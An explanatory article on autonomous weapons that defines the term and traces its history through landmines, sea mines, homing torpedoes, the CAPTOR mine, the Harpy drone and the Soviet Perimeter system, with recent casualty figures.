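# Landmines, the Soviet Dead Hand and other early autonomous weapons, and how they differ from weapons that learn

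## What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without a further human decision. The class is much older than drones with artificial intelligence (AI). It includes mines, some homing weapons and the automatic guns that defend warships against missiles. The Soviet Union also built a command system, Perimeter, to pass on a nuclear launch order if an attack killed the country's leaders or cut them off. The older devices follow rules that engineers wrote in advance. Some newer weapons follow rules that a computer derived from examples, and a weapon could in principle keep revising its rules while in use. Governments, lawyers and engineers disagree about how much this difference matters for predicting what a weapon will do, testing it, and deciding who is responsible for the harm it causes.

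A landmine is autonomous because no person chooses its target or the moment it explodes. The soldier who lays it chooses only the type of mine and the place, then leaves. Days or years later, the mine explodes when something presses on it with enough weight, and by then the soldier may have forgotten where it is. A soldier who fires a rifle, by contrast, chooses both the target and the moment to shoot, even if the bullet misses or hits somebody else.

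### The definition and its parts

Governments have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, as the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) acknowledges, and some of the competing definitions would exclude mines. Two widely used texts, however, define the term similarly. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, first published its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* in October 2025. The paper applies the term to weapons that, after a person has activated them, select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that sets American military policy on the subject, covers any weapon system that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further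 input from an operator. To engage a target here means to apply force to it.

The American wording may change. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS.

Both definitions describe a chain of events, and a landmine includes every step in its simplest possible form. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reduces a landmine to a single if–then rule: if the weight on the mine is between X and Y kilograms, detonate.

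The chain starts with activation, the last human act before the weapon can strike on its own. A person activates a mine by laying and arming it, and an automatic defence gun by switching it to the mode in which it fires by itself. The ICRC holds that each attack by an autonomous weapon begins at activation, even if the explosion comes much later, because this is a person's last chance to weigh whether the attack is lawful. On that view, a commander has to judge beforehand every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and period in which it is active.

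After activation, the weapon depends on its sensors, which may measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals. It cannot respond to anything they do not measure. A pressure plate, for example, registers only weight, so it cannot distinguish a soldier from a farmer.

The weapon then compares the sensor readings with a target profile, which describes a type of target rather than a particular one. A profile might be a range of weights, the sound of a ship's engine, or the radar or infrared signature of a type of vehicle. The trigger is the sensed condition that makes the weapon strike, such as a weight within the set range pressing on a mine's plate. Designers and users set the profile in advance, but someone or something else, very often the victim, determines when the trigger occurs. Finally, the weapon applies force, as when a mine explodes or a gun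 fires.

A weapon can fail at any of these links. According to the ICRC, its performance depends on whether the profile describes a military objective, the sensor detects accurately, the software or fuse works, and the strike lands where it should. An anti-vehicle mine may meet the last three conditions and still kill civilians, since a loaded bus can weigh as much as an army truck. Better manufacturing would not prevent this, because the mine's target profile does not distinguish between the two vehicles.

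In these definitions, a weapon "selects" a target when the match between sensor reading and target profile determines what it strikes. This does not require deliberation. Some advocates of such weapons describe them as making decisions, but the ICRC rejects this description and maintains that a person always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. That person does not choose, and probably will not know, which individual or object will trigger the strike or exactly when. Someone who lays a mine at least knows where the strike will happen, but the user of a loitering munition, a drone with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, may not.

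### Autonomy belongs to functions

Many weapons do a great deal by themselves without being autonomous in this sense. Boulanin and Verbruggen argue that calling a whole system autonomous is imprecise and perhaps meaningless, and that it is more useful to ask which tasks the machine carries out alone. A drone that finds its own targets raises many more legal and ethical difficulties than one that only finds its own way home. The ICRC likewise defines autonomous weapons by only two functions, selecting targets and applying force to them. A weapon does not meet this definition merely because it navigates by itself or can lock on to a target that a person has already defined.

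The Meteor, a European air-to-air missile for use beyond visual range, can navigate and track its target without help, but it is not an autonomous weapon because the target is chosen before launch. In this respect it is more like a rifle than a mine. Its control system combines sensor data with a mathematical model of its surroundings, compares the likely results of different courses, and works out the quickest and most energy-efficient route. It then tracks the target until it has an opportunity to attack.

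The US Department of Defense calls such weapons semi-autonomous, meaning that they are designed to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank, because a weapon free to attack any member of a general class is using a target profile.

Some homing missiles are borderline cases. They lock on only after launch, when the seeker in the nose picks up whatever lies within its field of view. The directive still treats them as semi-autonomous if their crews use tactics that maximize the chance that only the chosen targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. The classification therefore depends partly on how the crew uses the missile. If a crew fired the same missile into a stretch of sea hoping an enemy ship would be there, the seeker would pick the target,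 and the missile would work much like a mine.

*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a Just Security essay written while the directive's update was pending, describes a harder case. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the target the operator selected, since the formation no longer exists. The directive does not specify how closely a group must stay together to count as the same group.

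The essay also discusses the opposite case, a weapon that can do more than its users permit. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can carry out an entire mission by itself. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that once the drone has identified a possible target, an operator must still make the final decision to attack or abort. The military would therefore be using a drone capable of autonomy as a semi-autonomous weapon. It is more exact to call a weapon's mode of use autonomous than the weapon itself, and the ICRC allows for this by including weapons that work autonomously only in some modes.

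### Three questions that people run together

In public debate, "autonomous" can mean that no human controls a weapon, that the weapon is clever, or that it learns. A weapon can have any one of these properties without the others.

The definition depends on whether a human decides at the moment of firing. Specialists often say a person is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot complete its task without human input, "on the loop" if it can do so while a person watches and is able to intervene, and "out of the loop" if nobody can intervene. The ICRC and the Department of Defense both count weapons with a person on the loop as autonomous, because they will fire if the supervisor does nothing. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that most weapons able to find and attack targets by themselves were defensive systems under human supervision, and that militaries intended them to fire automatically only when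 they judged that a human would not have time to respond. In those situations, a supervisor may be able to cease fire after a mistake more easily than prevent one.

A weapon's complexity does not determine whether it is autonomous, although some engineers use the word as if it did. They reserve "automatic" for devices that step mechanically through a fixed procedure, "automated" for more capable ones, and "autonomous" for machines that can pursue a goal in circumstances their designers did not foresee. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the boundaries between these categories are contested and that systems are hard to classify in practice. The ICRC's definition avoids this problem because it does not depend on sophistication. It includes mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons and does not require AI. UNODA also states that AI is not a prerequisite. A mine is autonomous even though it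 follows one crude rule, because nobody decides at the moment of the strike, whereas the Meteor missile has an elaborate control system but does not pick its target.

The remaining question is whether the weapon's behaviour changes with experience. A fixed-rule weapon follows a rule that its designers wrote and that does not change in use, even if the weapon keeps a count or runs a timer. A trained weapon follows a rule that it acquired by training on examples before use and that its makers then froze. A learning weapon follows a rule that keeps changing during use in response to what happens to the weapon.

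The phrase "machine learning" blurs the last two. It refers to making software by having a program extract statistical patterns from large amounts of data, so that programmers need not spell out the solution themselves. The program may or may not keep changing after its makers install it in a weapon. Just Security mentions the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that can reportedly use AI to perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. If the reports are right, the V2U is autonomous, but they do not establish that its rule changes between or during flights. The distinction matters legally because the ICRC has some of its strongest doubts about weapons whose functioning can change after the attack has begun, so that force is applied in circumstances the user did not foresee.

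Two other kinds of variation are easy to mistake for learning. A missile that turns when its target turns is applying a fixed rule to new information, and it would respond the same way if it received the same information again. Some programs also include an element of chance. Boulanin and Verbruggen give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that turns left or right at random when it meets an obstacle. It may behave differently in two identical situations without having learned anything from the first. They add that designers of safety-critical systems, including weapons, rarely use such methods because they are unpredictable.

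### Where Perimeter fits

Perimeter, which many writers call the Dead Hand, is a command system and does not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. It is designed to send a launch order to nuclear forces when the people who would normally give that order are dead or out of contact, and the missiles that receive the order carry out the strike. It has no target profile of the kind a mine has.

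Dead Hand raises the mine's central problem at the level of command. Somebody has to activate it beforehand, for circumstances they may not live to see, and what happens later depends on conditions that nobody can fully describe in advance. The questions about firing decisions, complexity and change with experience apply to it as they do to a weapon. The most important question is how much a living person can still decide once the system is active.

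Definitions that cover only the weapon tend to miss systems like Perimeter. The ICRC's paper leaves out computer systems that help people make decisions. Just Security warns that autonomy may in future lie less in the single weapon than in the network that connects weapons, sensors and commanders. CSIS discusses treating the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system itself. In Perimeter, which dates from the Cold War, the important choices about automation lay in the chain of command, well before any missile was launched.

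## Landmines and sea mines

A mine is an explosive charge left in place for a passing person, vehicle or ship to set off. Chinese soldiers knew of such weapons by the fourteenth century. The *Huolongjing*, a military treatise of the early Ming dynasty, describes charges hidden in a trench and set off by the enemy's movement. Chinese writers did not fully describe the trigger until the early seventeenth century. Troops stepped on concealed boards, which released a mechanism that struck sparks from flint. Another device used halberds and pikes as bait. Soldiers planted them in the ground above a hidden charge, and anyone who pulled on one lit the fuses. Both devices were meant to kill enemy soldiers, but the first responded to any sufficient weight and the second to any tug, so a porter or a looting villager would also have set them off.

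### From gunpowder to mass minefields

The German engineer Samuel Zimmermann devised a comparable mine at Augsburg in 1573. It was a buried charge of black powder with a flintlock that fired when someone stepped on the mine or tripped a wire. Armies placed such mines on the slopes in front of forts. They were probably not very effective, because a flintlock soon stops working without maintenance and black powder spoils in the damp. These faults also made the mines unlikely to stay dangerous long after a garrison had left.

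Later engineers removed both faults. In the nineteenth century, the percussion cap, a small charge that explodes when struck, replaced the flintlock, and armies and navies used pressure-operated mines on land and at sea in the Crimean War of 1853–1856. After the First World War the standard filling became TNT, which damp does not affect. Soldiers could now leave a mine unattended and expect it to work, but this reliability also meant that minefields stayed dangerous long after they were laid.

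In the American Civil War, the Confederate general Gabriel Rains laid thousands of landmines, then called torpedoes, beginning at Yorktown in 1862. They were artillery shells with pressure caps. Mines caused only a few hundred casualties in the whole war, but they frightened Union troops and slowed their advance. Many on both sides thought them barbaric. Union generals responded by forcing Confederate prisoners to dig up the mines.

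Landmines mattered little in most of the First World War, because machine guns, barbed wire and artillery did more to stop infantry. The arrival of the tank changed that, and in the Second World War armies laid tens of millions of mines. At El Alamein in Egypt in 1942, the Germans laid about half a million in two fields, five miles deep, that ran across the entire battlefield, and defended them with guns. The Allies won but lost more than half their tanks, a fifth of them to mines. The Soviet army laid over a million mines at Kursk the following year. A commander laying mines on this scale can judge the minefield as a whole but can hardly foresee each explosion.

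### What landmines sense

Most landmines respond to pressure, from a footstep for antipersonnel mines and from a wheel or track for anti-tank mines. This target profile is very wide. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' yearly survey, records that an elephant stepped on an explosive device in Burkina Faso in March 2025. Six months later, a device in Togo killed a refugee family of five in a donkey cart, though the Monitor notes that researchers struggle to confirm whether victims in the region set off such devices themselves.

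A tripwire mine detonates when something pulls a wire stretched above the ground. That could be grazing cattle, a falling branch or a patrol from the side that set the wire.

Some mines also explode when somebody moves them. In the Second World War the Germans fitted anti-tank mines with devices that did this and surrounded them with antipersonnel mines, to make it harder for enemy engineers to clear a path. After a war, civilian deminers and curious children can also set off these mines. In April 2025 a boy in Pakistan picked up an object that looked like a toy, and it exploded and critically injured him.

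Anti-tank mines can also respond to sound, vibration, magnetism, infrared or radio signals, according to GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a study of American mines in the 1991 Gulf War by the audit office of the US Congress. These sensors let a mine explode near a vehicle that never touches it. A tractor could also set off some of these sensors, because it too has a steel body and a noisy engine.

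Some weapons that armies call mines are not autonomous. A soldier normally fires the American Claymore, which sprays fragments in one direction, and chooses the target and the moment. With a tripwire, it becomes an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon told GAO in 2002 that it did not approve Claymores with tripwires or other unattended fuses outside Korea.

### Sea mines and the sensors of the Second World War

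Navies had faced the same choice much earlier. In 1842 the American inventor Samuel Colt blew up an old schooner in the Potomac River by sending an electric current from a station five miles away. With such a system, an observer on shore could let a friendly ship pass and detonate a mine under an enemy one. It needed a cable, a clear view and a crew on duty, so it suited harbour defence. A contact mine needed none of these because it exploded when a hull struck it.

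Russia laid contact mines in the Baltic during the Crimean War to protect the naval base at Kronstadt. In June 1855 several exploded against British warships, but the charges were too small to sink them. Confederate mines did more damage. At Mobile Bay in August 1864, the Union ironclad *Tecumseh* struck one and sank within minutes. Admiral David Farragut then led the rest of the fleet across the minefield without losing another ship to it, probably because long immersion had spoiled many of the mines.

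A contact mine's target profile is any hull that touches it. The people who lay one usually intend it for a warship, but a neutral freighter or a fishing boat fits the profile equally well. Storms can also break a mine's mooring and set it adrift. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905, mines sank several battleships, and many other mines then drifted through Chinese waters. China had been neutral in the war, and its delegates told the Hague peace conference of 1907 that these mines had killed five or six hundred Chinese civilians.

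In 1918 the American and British navies laid about 70,000 contact mines between Scotland and Norway to keep German submarines out of the Atlantic. Clearing them lasted well into 1919.

An influence mine explodes without contact when it senses a physical effect of a nearby ship. Several navies had experimented with such mines, and Germany made them a serious threat in the autumn of 1939 by laying magnetic mines off British ports. A steel ship disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and a magnetic mine on the seabed responds to the change as the ship passes overhead. In November these mines sank the *Simon Bolivar*, a passenger liner from the Netherlands, which was still neutral.

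Later that month the British recovered a magnetic mine from the mudflats at Shoeburyness and worked out what it sensed. They then fitted ships with electric coils that cancelled much of the hull's magnetism. The coils worked well because every mine of that design followed the same rule. Perversely, a warship with coils could now pass over a mine that would still sink a merchant ship without them.

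Acoustic mines, which Germany introduced in 1940, respond to the noise of engines and propellers. A hospital ship can make the same kind of noise as a destroyer. Minesweepers towed or carried noisemakers that imitated this noise to explode the mines at a safe distance.

The third kind of influence mine responded to the drop in water pressure beneath a moving ship. Germany began using these mines in June 1944, off Normandy. Sweeping crews found the pressure drop very hard to imitate, since a decoy had to displace nearly as much water as a real ship. Waves also change the pressure, so designers paired the pressure sensor with a magnetic or acoustic one. Ocean swell, most small boats, and ships moving slowly enough did not set off these paired sensors, but a large civilian ship at its normal speed could. Some influence mines also counted passing ships before they exploded.

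Each of these sensors let designers describe a ship's physical characteristics more exactly, but none detected the ship's flag or cargo, which largely determine whether an attack on it is lawful.

### Why the danger outlasts the war

Once laid, an ordinary mine stays active for as long as its parts work, even after a ceasefire. Its trigger and target profile stay the same while the people nearby, the use of the land and sometimes the ground itself change.

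In Syria, the clearest recent case, casualties from mines and other leftover explosives rose by more than half in 2025, to 1,602, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press report. The danger rose because large numbers of civilians returned home after the government of Bashar al-Assad fell at the end of 2024, moving back onto ground where the explosives already lay.

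A similar process continues in Cambodia decades after its wars. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor reports that in 2024 clearance groups recorded 466 newly suspected hazardous areas there, covering about 76 square kilometres. Local people had found the evidence as they began using land that earlier surveys could not reach.

Mines can also move or disappear from view without anybody touching them. According to GAO, US Marines in the Gulf War found that blowing sand covered mines on the surface and exposed buried ones. A map drawn when the mines were laid may therefore mislead the people who clear the field. Nigeria, Guinea-Bissau and Mauritania all declared clearance complete and later reported newly discovered mined areas.

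Mine clearance is slow. Of the 32 countries that still had clearance deadlines under the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty in October 2025, 26 had been clearing mines for 20 years or more. *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), from the clearance charity Mines Advisory Group (MAG), gives 2025 totals of 163 square kilometres cleared and 115,000 antipersonnel mines destroyed. The Germans laid more than four times that many mines, of all kinds, for the battle of El Alamein alone.

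Minefields also close land that contains no mines. In 2024, countries with clearance deadlines released about 1,115 square kilometres of land for use. Almost 80% of it needed no clearing because surveyors had gathered information and concluded that it was not contaminated. Until then, nearby residents had good reason to keep off it.

### Counting the victims

The campaign published the newest global count, for 2025, in *Landmine Monitor 2026* on November 24, 2026. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people that year, 10% more than in 2024 and the most since 2020. At least 1,955 died and 4,930 were injured, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), a Norwegian news report. That leaves 44 people unaccounted for, presumably because researchers could not establish whether they survived, as happened with nine people in the 2024 count.

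Civilians made up about 84% of the 2025 total. The share of children is less clear because summaries of the 2026 Landmine Monitor differ. ABC News reports that half of the civilian casualties were children, which would be roughly 2,900. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports that half of all casualties were children, which would be nearly 3,500. The lower number is more plausible, since the previous year's edition found that children made up 46% of the civilian casualties whose age was known.

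Even the civilian share is approximate. For 2024, a press release from the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) put it at 90%, while the full survey gave 86%.

Myanmar had the most casualties of any country for the third year running, with 1,891. Both the army and the militias fighting it use mines widely. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes part of the global toll to new use, production and acquisition of antipersonnel mines. This explanation fits Myanmar much better than Syria, where casualties rose because civilians returned.

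The totals include people hurt by mines of every type, by unexploded bomblets from cluster munitions and by other explosive remnants of war, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* (2026). Some of these remnants, such as artillery shells that failed to explode on impact, were never autonomous weapons. Mines still cause a large part of the harm. Improvised mines, which armed groups usually make themselves, caused more casualties in 2024 than any other type of device, as they had for almost a decade.

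The Monitor treats its figures as a minimum because many casualties go unreported, and its counts depend heavily on the available records. In June 2026, its provisional figure for Myanmar was 745, based only on data from the UN children's agency. Five months later, the final count was more than twice as high. Records can also overstate the number of mine casualties. Nigeria's government reported 577 antipersonnel mine casualties for 2025, while the Monitor's provisional count was 296. UN data for the country's northeast contained the same total as the government's, but attributed a third of the incidents to airstrikes and artillery fire, whose victims the Monitor doesn't count.

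### Mines that switch themselves off

Engineers have tried to solve the problem of persistence by limiting how long a mine stays active. A self-destructing mine explodes by itself after a set time. A self-deactivating mine loses the ability to fire, usually because its battery runs down, but the explosive remains on the ground.

American scatterable mines, which aircraft or artillery spread over the surface in large numbers, combine the two methods. According to the US Army's 1998 field manual, which GAO quotes, launch starts a countdown that gives the mines time to come to rest. Each mine then tests its own circuits, and about 0.5% fail the test and explode immediately. The others stay active until something triggers them or their time runs out, after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days depending on the setting. The timer has some tolerance, so mines set for 4 hours begin to explode after 3 hours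 and 12 minutes. If a mine fails to self-destruct, its battery should be dead within 120 days.

The Pentagon told GAO that self-destruction works 99.99% of the time and self-deactivation more than 99.999% of the time. It reported that none of the almost 67,000 mines it tested at a proving ground over 14 years remained live afterwards. But the Army's manual warned that 2 to 5% of these mines fail to self-destruct as intended, which is at least 200 times the failure rate the Pentagon claimed.

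The Gulf War tested the claimed failure rate in combat. American forces reported using about 118,000 self-destructing mines, so at that rate about 12 should have remained. After the war, Kuwait divided the battlefield into seven sectors and hired an American company, Conventional Munitions Systems (CMS), to clear one of them. In that sector alone, CMS reported finding 1,977 American scatterable mines that had not destroyed themselves.

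In its reply to the audit, the Department of Defense called the company's data unreliable. CMS had reported finding 746 dud RAAM anti-tank mines, although American forces had fired only 432. The department concluded that the clearance teams had misidentified ordnance and confused the names of mine systems. It also accused the auditors of mixing up mines with other unexploded munitions, which had failed in far greater numbers.

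The objection about the RAAM is fair, and nobody has resolved the discrepancy, but the 99.99% figure is too high even if all 746 disputed mines are excluded. The remaining 1,231 are about a hundred times the number expected at that rate for the whole war. Pentagon experts also suggested that some use of mines went unrecorded, but this would not account for the difference either. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, American forces would have had to lay some 12 million mines to leave 1,231 behind, and they took only 2.2 million to the region. The Pentagon offered no alternative count, and one of its own studies of cleanup costs used the CMS data. The official who ran its mine programme had also visited the operation and judged the recording of ordnance thorough and accurate.

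An Army study from July 2000 also found dud rates of over 7% for one version of the RAAM mine and over 10% for another. Field manuals warn that self-destructing mines become less reliable on sand, snow, hillsides and hard surfaces, and between 5 and 15% of scattered mines come to rest on their edges. Good results at a proving ground may therefore be a poor predictor of how the mines perform on a desert battlefield.

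A mine that fails to self-destruct may also be unable to explode, which may explain part of the disagreement. In a test of another American system, the Volcano, 66 of 564 mines failed in some way. Of these, 24 had never armed and only one could still have exploded. On this evidence, probably several percent of mines fail to self-destruct and a much smaller share remain dangerous, but one dangerous mine is too few to estimate that share with any confidence.

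A person who finds such a mine may not be able to tell which kind of dud it is, because the two may look the same. Gator mines were the type US forces had used most, and American bomb-disposal procedure was to leave them alone for 22 days, one and a half times the longest timer setting, and then normally to blow them up from a distance. Former CMS staff told GAO that some apparent Gator duds had exploded with no visible cause more than a year after the war, long after their batteries should have died. They suspected that the desert heat was the cause, which would mean that a mine can explode even when its battery is dead.

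### The military case and the humanitarian reply

Armies use mines to do some of the work of soldiers. American doctrine at the time of the Gulf War listed three main uses: protecting forces, shaping the battlefield and reducing the number of troops needed. A minefield can block a route, slow an attack or push enemy vehicles towards a place where guns can hit them. Mines help most when a weaker army is defending suitable ground. When the Soviet Union invaded Finland in 1939 with over 6,000 tanks, lakes and forests confined the tanks to roads and tracks, and the Finns mined their defensive line. Finland and four other European states have left the Mine Ban Treaty, citing their security, and Finland is again preparing to lay mines on its border with Russia.

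Self-destruction should strengthen this case, since a commander could block ground today and cross it next week. But even the side that scatters mines may not know where they are, and in the Gulf War poor records undermined the advantage. An Army review quoted by GAO found that the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, and that ground units unknowingly manoeuvred through the resulting minefields.

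Timothy Connolly, a Gulf War veteran and former Pentagon official, told Human Rights Watch in the 1990s that many American officers had privately said they would never use scatterable mines in their own area of operations, even self-destructing ones. They would not risk their soldiers' lives on a promise that the self-destruct mechanism would work.

The effect of the mines in the Gulf is unknown. No service attributed any enemy losses to them, and the Pentagon gave GAO no clear evidence that they had restricted enemy movement. This is weak evidence against mines in general, because records from the war were incomplete and counts of enemy losses miss forces that avoided a minefield. The Pentagon also objected that a single war could not show how useful mines are, and GAO agreed that its study was not a general assessment.

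Campaigners against mines reply that the military benefit is brief and the harm can last for generations. Mark Hiznay, an editor of *Landmine Monitor*, argued in the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's 2025 press release that the countries leaving the treaty would face decades of expensive clearance and care for new victims if they used mines. A timer only partly addresses this objection, because until it runs out the mine has as wide a target profile as any other, and refugees may be on the road within those 15 days. Afterwards, even a small share of duds can keep people off the land, because nobody can tell from a distance which mines are harmless.

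A reliable timer would still prevent many of the injuries that happen years after a war, such as those suffered by Syrians returning home. But most of today's victims are not hurt by advanced American mines. Improvised mines cause the most casualties, and the groups that make them have little reason to add a timer. In Ukraine, volunteers have 3D-printed antipersonnel mines for drones to drop. One group said its mines have no self-destruct mechanism, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor.

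After the Gulf War, American military reviews proposed another remedy: scatterable mines that commanders could turn on and off, so that they could open a lane for their own troops. Commanders could also turn the mines off at a ceasefire, provided the signal reached them and their receivers still worked. While a mine was on, the next person or vehicle to match its target profile would still set it off.

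## Homing torpedoes, radar-hunting drones and automatic defence guns

A mine stays in place until something sets it off. In 1943 the German and American navies began using torpedoes that followed their targets by sound, and by the 1990s armed forces also had drones that hunted radars and guns that fired at missiles without an order. These weapons could respond to a moving target because each new measurement changed their course or aim, but the rule that turned measurements into movements stayed the same.

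### Steering towards the louder side

An ordinary torpedo runs straight, so it misses if the target turns or the crew misjudges the target's speed. The first American homing torpedo was the Mark 24, nicknamed FIDO, which aircraft dropped near submarines that had just dived. It carried four hydrophones, or underwater microphones, spaced around its middle. The torpedo's body blocked some of the sound, so a submarine to the left produced a stronger signal in the left hydrophone than in the right. A circuit subtracted one signal from the other, and a motor turned the rudder towards the stronger side. The upper and lower hydrophones controlled depth in the same way.

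As the nose swung towards the noise, the difference between the signals shrank. The rudder angle shrank in proportion, according to the Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946*. When the signals were equal, the torpedo was pointing at the submarine's propeller. If the submarine turned, the difference returned and the rudder moved again. Engineers call this feedback control, in which a device such as a thermostat repeatedly measures an error and acts to reduce it.

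The rule was simple enough for a circuit built from radio parts to carry out. A. C. Dickieson, whose Bell Labs group designed the electronics, recalls in *Early 'Smart Bombs' At Bell Labs* that the design needed 21 vacuum tubes. The circuit kept no record of earlier attacks.

FIDO homed in on any loud enough noise in its frequency range, which could include the noise of a friendly ship. The designers therefore made its depth control take over again if it rose to within about 40 feet of the surface, pulling it away from the noise. Allied aircraft also avoided dropping it when they were working with surface ships. Even so, a homing torpedo once chased the British escort carrier HMS *Biter*. Nobody could recall a FIDO after releasing it, although its battery lasted only about ten minutes.

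Aircraft dropped 204 FIDO torpedoes on submarines and sank 37, a success rate of about 18%, roughly twice that of air-dropped depth charges. Whether FIDO selected its own target is debatable. The aircrew had usually chosen one submarine, as with missiles that lock on after launch, but the torpedo followed the loudest noise it picked up.

The German T-5, which U-boats fired mainly at the warships escorting convoys, had a cruder steering rule. *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, an American study of the wartime effort to defeat it, describes two hydrophones in the nose of a captured T-5, each pointing 30 degrees to one side. If L and R are the sound levels from the left and right in decibels, and D is a threshold, the rule for a shot from ahead of the target was:

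- if L − R is greater than D, put the rudder hard left;
- if R − L is greater than D, put it hard right;
- otherwise, leave the rudder where it is.

For the noise of a ship, D was only 2 or 3 decibels. The last line of the rule mattered when the torpedo overshot the ship. The hydrophones picked up little from behind, so the torpedo kept circling until it detected the ship again. For shots from behind the target, the crew chose a different setting, which returned the torpedo to its original course after several seconds without a clear difference.

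The T-5 could also home on the submarine that fired it. To reduce this danger, it ran for 500 metres before the hydrophones could affect the steering, and the German command ordered crews to dive and keep silent after firing. This left the crews little chance to see what they had hit. After the first large attack, on two Atlantic convoys in September 1943, the Germans claimed to have sunk 12 escorts but had sunk only three.

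### How decoys exploited the rule

The steering rule contained nothing that was specific to a ship, so a louder object could take the ship's place. American analysts calculated in advance what would happen when sounds arrived from two sources. In one of their examples, a source on the right gives a level of 2 decibels in the right channel and −12 in the left, so the torpedo turns right. A second source, ten decibels louder, then appears on the left and gives 8 in the left channel and −3 in the right. The levels in each channel combine by the formula

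total = 10 log₁₀(10^(a/10) + 10^(b/10)),

where a and b are the levels from the two sources. The totals come to about 8 on the left and 3 on the right. The left side now leads by 5 decibels, which is more than the threshold, and the torpedo turns away from the first source.

The Allies produced the louder sound with pairs of steel bars or pipes that ships towed about 200 yards behind them. Water rushing between the pipes made them bang together. A later American model was 20 to 25 decibels louder than a small escort ship at one of the frequencies tested, which means at least a hundred times the sound power. The noise attracted the torpedo, which then circled or weaved around the decoy until the ship had gone. But the noise also interfered with the ship's own sonar and warned U-boats that a ship was coming.

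The ship was still in danger if a torpedo passed right over the noisemaker. The noisemaker would then be behind the torpedo, where its hydrophones were least sensitive, and the ship would be ahead. The British first towed two noisemakers side by side, so that if a torpedo passed over one, the other would be to its side. The Americans towed only one because they estimated that the hydrophones would pick up enough sound from behind.

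In June 1944 the US Navy captured a U-boat with two T-5s aboard, and measurements showed that their hydrophones were much less sensitive to sound from behind than the Americans had assumed. But the single noisemaker worked well in 20 test runs that October. The torpedo swung so widely from side to side that it never passed directly over the decoy.

Analysts could not explain the swing until after the war. The sharp clatter of the pipes affected the amplifier differently from the steadier noise of a ship. At close range it raised the threshold D from 2 or 3 decibels to more than 12, so the rudder reversed much too late. Although the T-5 followed a fixed rule and the Americans had two working examples to take apart, they failed to predict how the torpedo would respond to an unfamiliar kind of sound.

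The analysts attributed 51 hits to acoustic torpedoes by the end of the war, seven of them on ships that were towing a noisemaker. These figures don't give the decoys' failure rate, because the Allies rarely knew about torpedoes that missed. Later histories give a higher total, with up to 77 ships sunk by about 650 torpedoes. German engineers designed a version that was harder to decoy, but the war ended before U-boats could use it in combat. The torpedoes already in service could not adapt to the noisemakers, no matter how many torpedoes missed.

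### A mine that releases a torpedo

The American CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", waited in place like a mine and then released a torpedo to pursue its target. Aircraft or submarines laid it in deep water during the Cold War. An anchor held a container below the surface with a Mark 46 homing torpedo inside. Military Periscope, a reference service on weapons, also lists a device for analysing threats and a library of acoustic signatures among its important parts.

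CAPTOR listened for targets without sending out sonar pulses. According to the VP-4 Association's *Mk 60 CAPTOR Mine*, a page from a US Navy patrol squadron's veterans' group, the mine had enough computing power to distinguish the sound of a submarine from that of a surface ship. When it classified a sound as a submarine, it released the torpedo, which attacked only submerged targets. CAPTOR therefore had a much narrower target profile than a contact mine, and a merchant ship passing overhead should have been safe.

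Once a crew had laid the mine, it could launch its torpedo without further human action or approval, possibly long after the crew had gone home. A commander could limit the risk to friendly submarines by keeping them out of the area, much as an army keeps its own troops out of a minefield.

CAPTOR is no longer in service. The defence publisher Janes reports that CAPTOR's intended replacement, Hammerhead, will use the newer Mark 54 torpedo and cover a larger area.

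### The drone that waits for a radar

Air defence crews use radar to find aircraft, but a transmitting radar reveals its position. An anti-radiation missile homes in on the transmissions. The crew's simplest protection is to switch the radar off, since the missile will probably fly past before they need the radar again. This is much less effective against Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that can circle overhead and wait for the radar to come back on.

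Israel developed the Harpy drone after using anti-radiation missiles and decoy drones successfully against air defences in Lebanon in 1982. Boulanin and Verbruggen explain that the user of such a weapon gives it a route and a search area before launch. The drone flies to the area, switches on its seeker and looks for radar signals that match its instructions. If it finds one, it dives at the source and explodes. Some later versions can rank several types of radar and switch to a secondary target if the preferred one does not appear.

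The Harpy works without human control from launch to impact, so the people who launch it must judge beforehand what might be transmitting in the area. It detects radio signals and cannot distinguish a radar in an empty field from one beside a block of flats. A radar crew can avoid detection by keeping the radar off, but then they cannot use it while the drone is overhead. One later version, the Harpy NG, can stay in the air for nine hours.

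Israel's Harop, a descendant of the Harpy, can also work with an operator, who watches through its cameras and can call off the attack until a few seconds before impact. Azerbaijan reportedly used it in this mode in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016. Having an operator let Azerbaijan attack targets that a weapon searching only for radar signals could not have found, including a bus full of Armenian volunteers.

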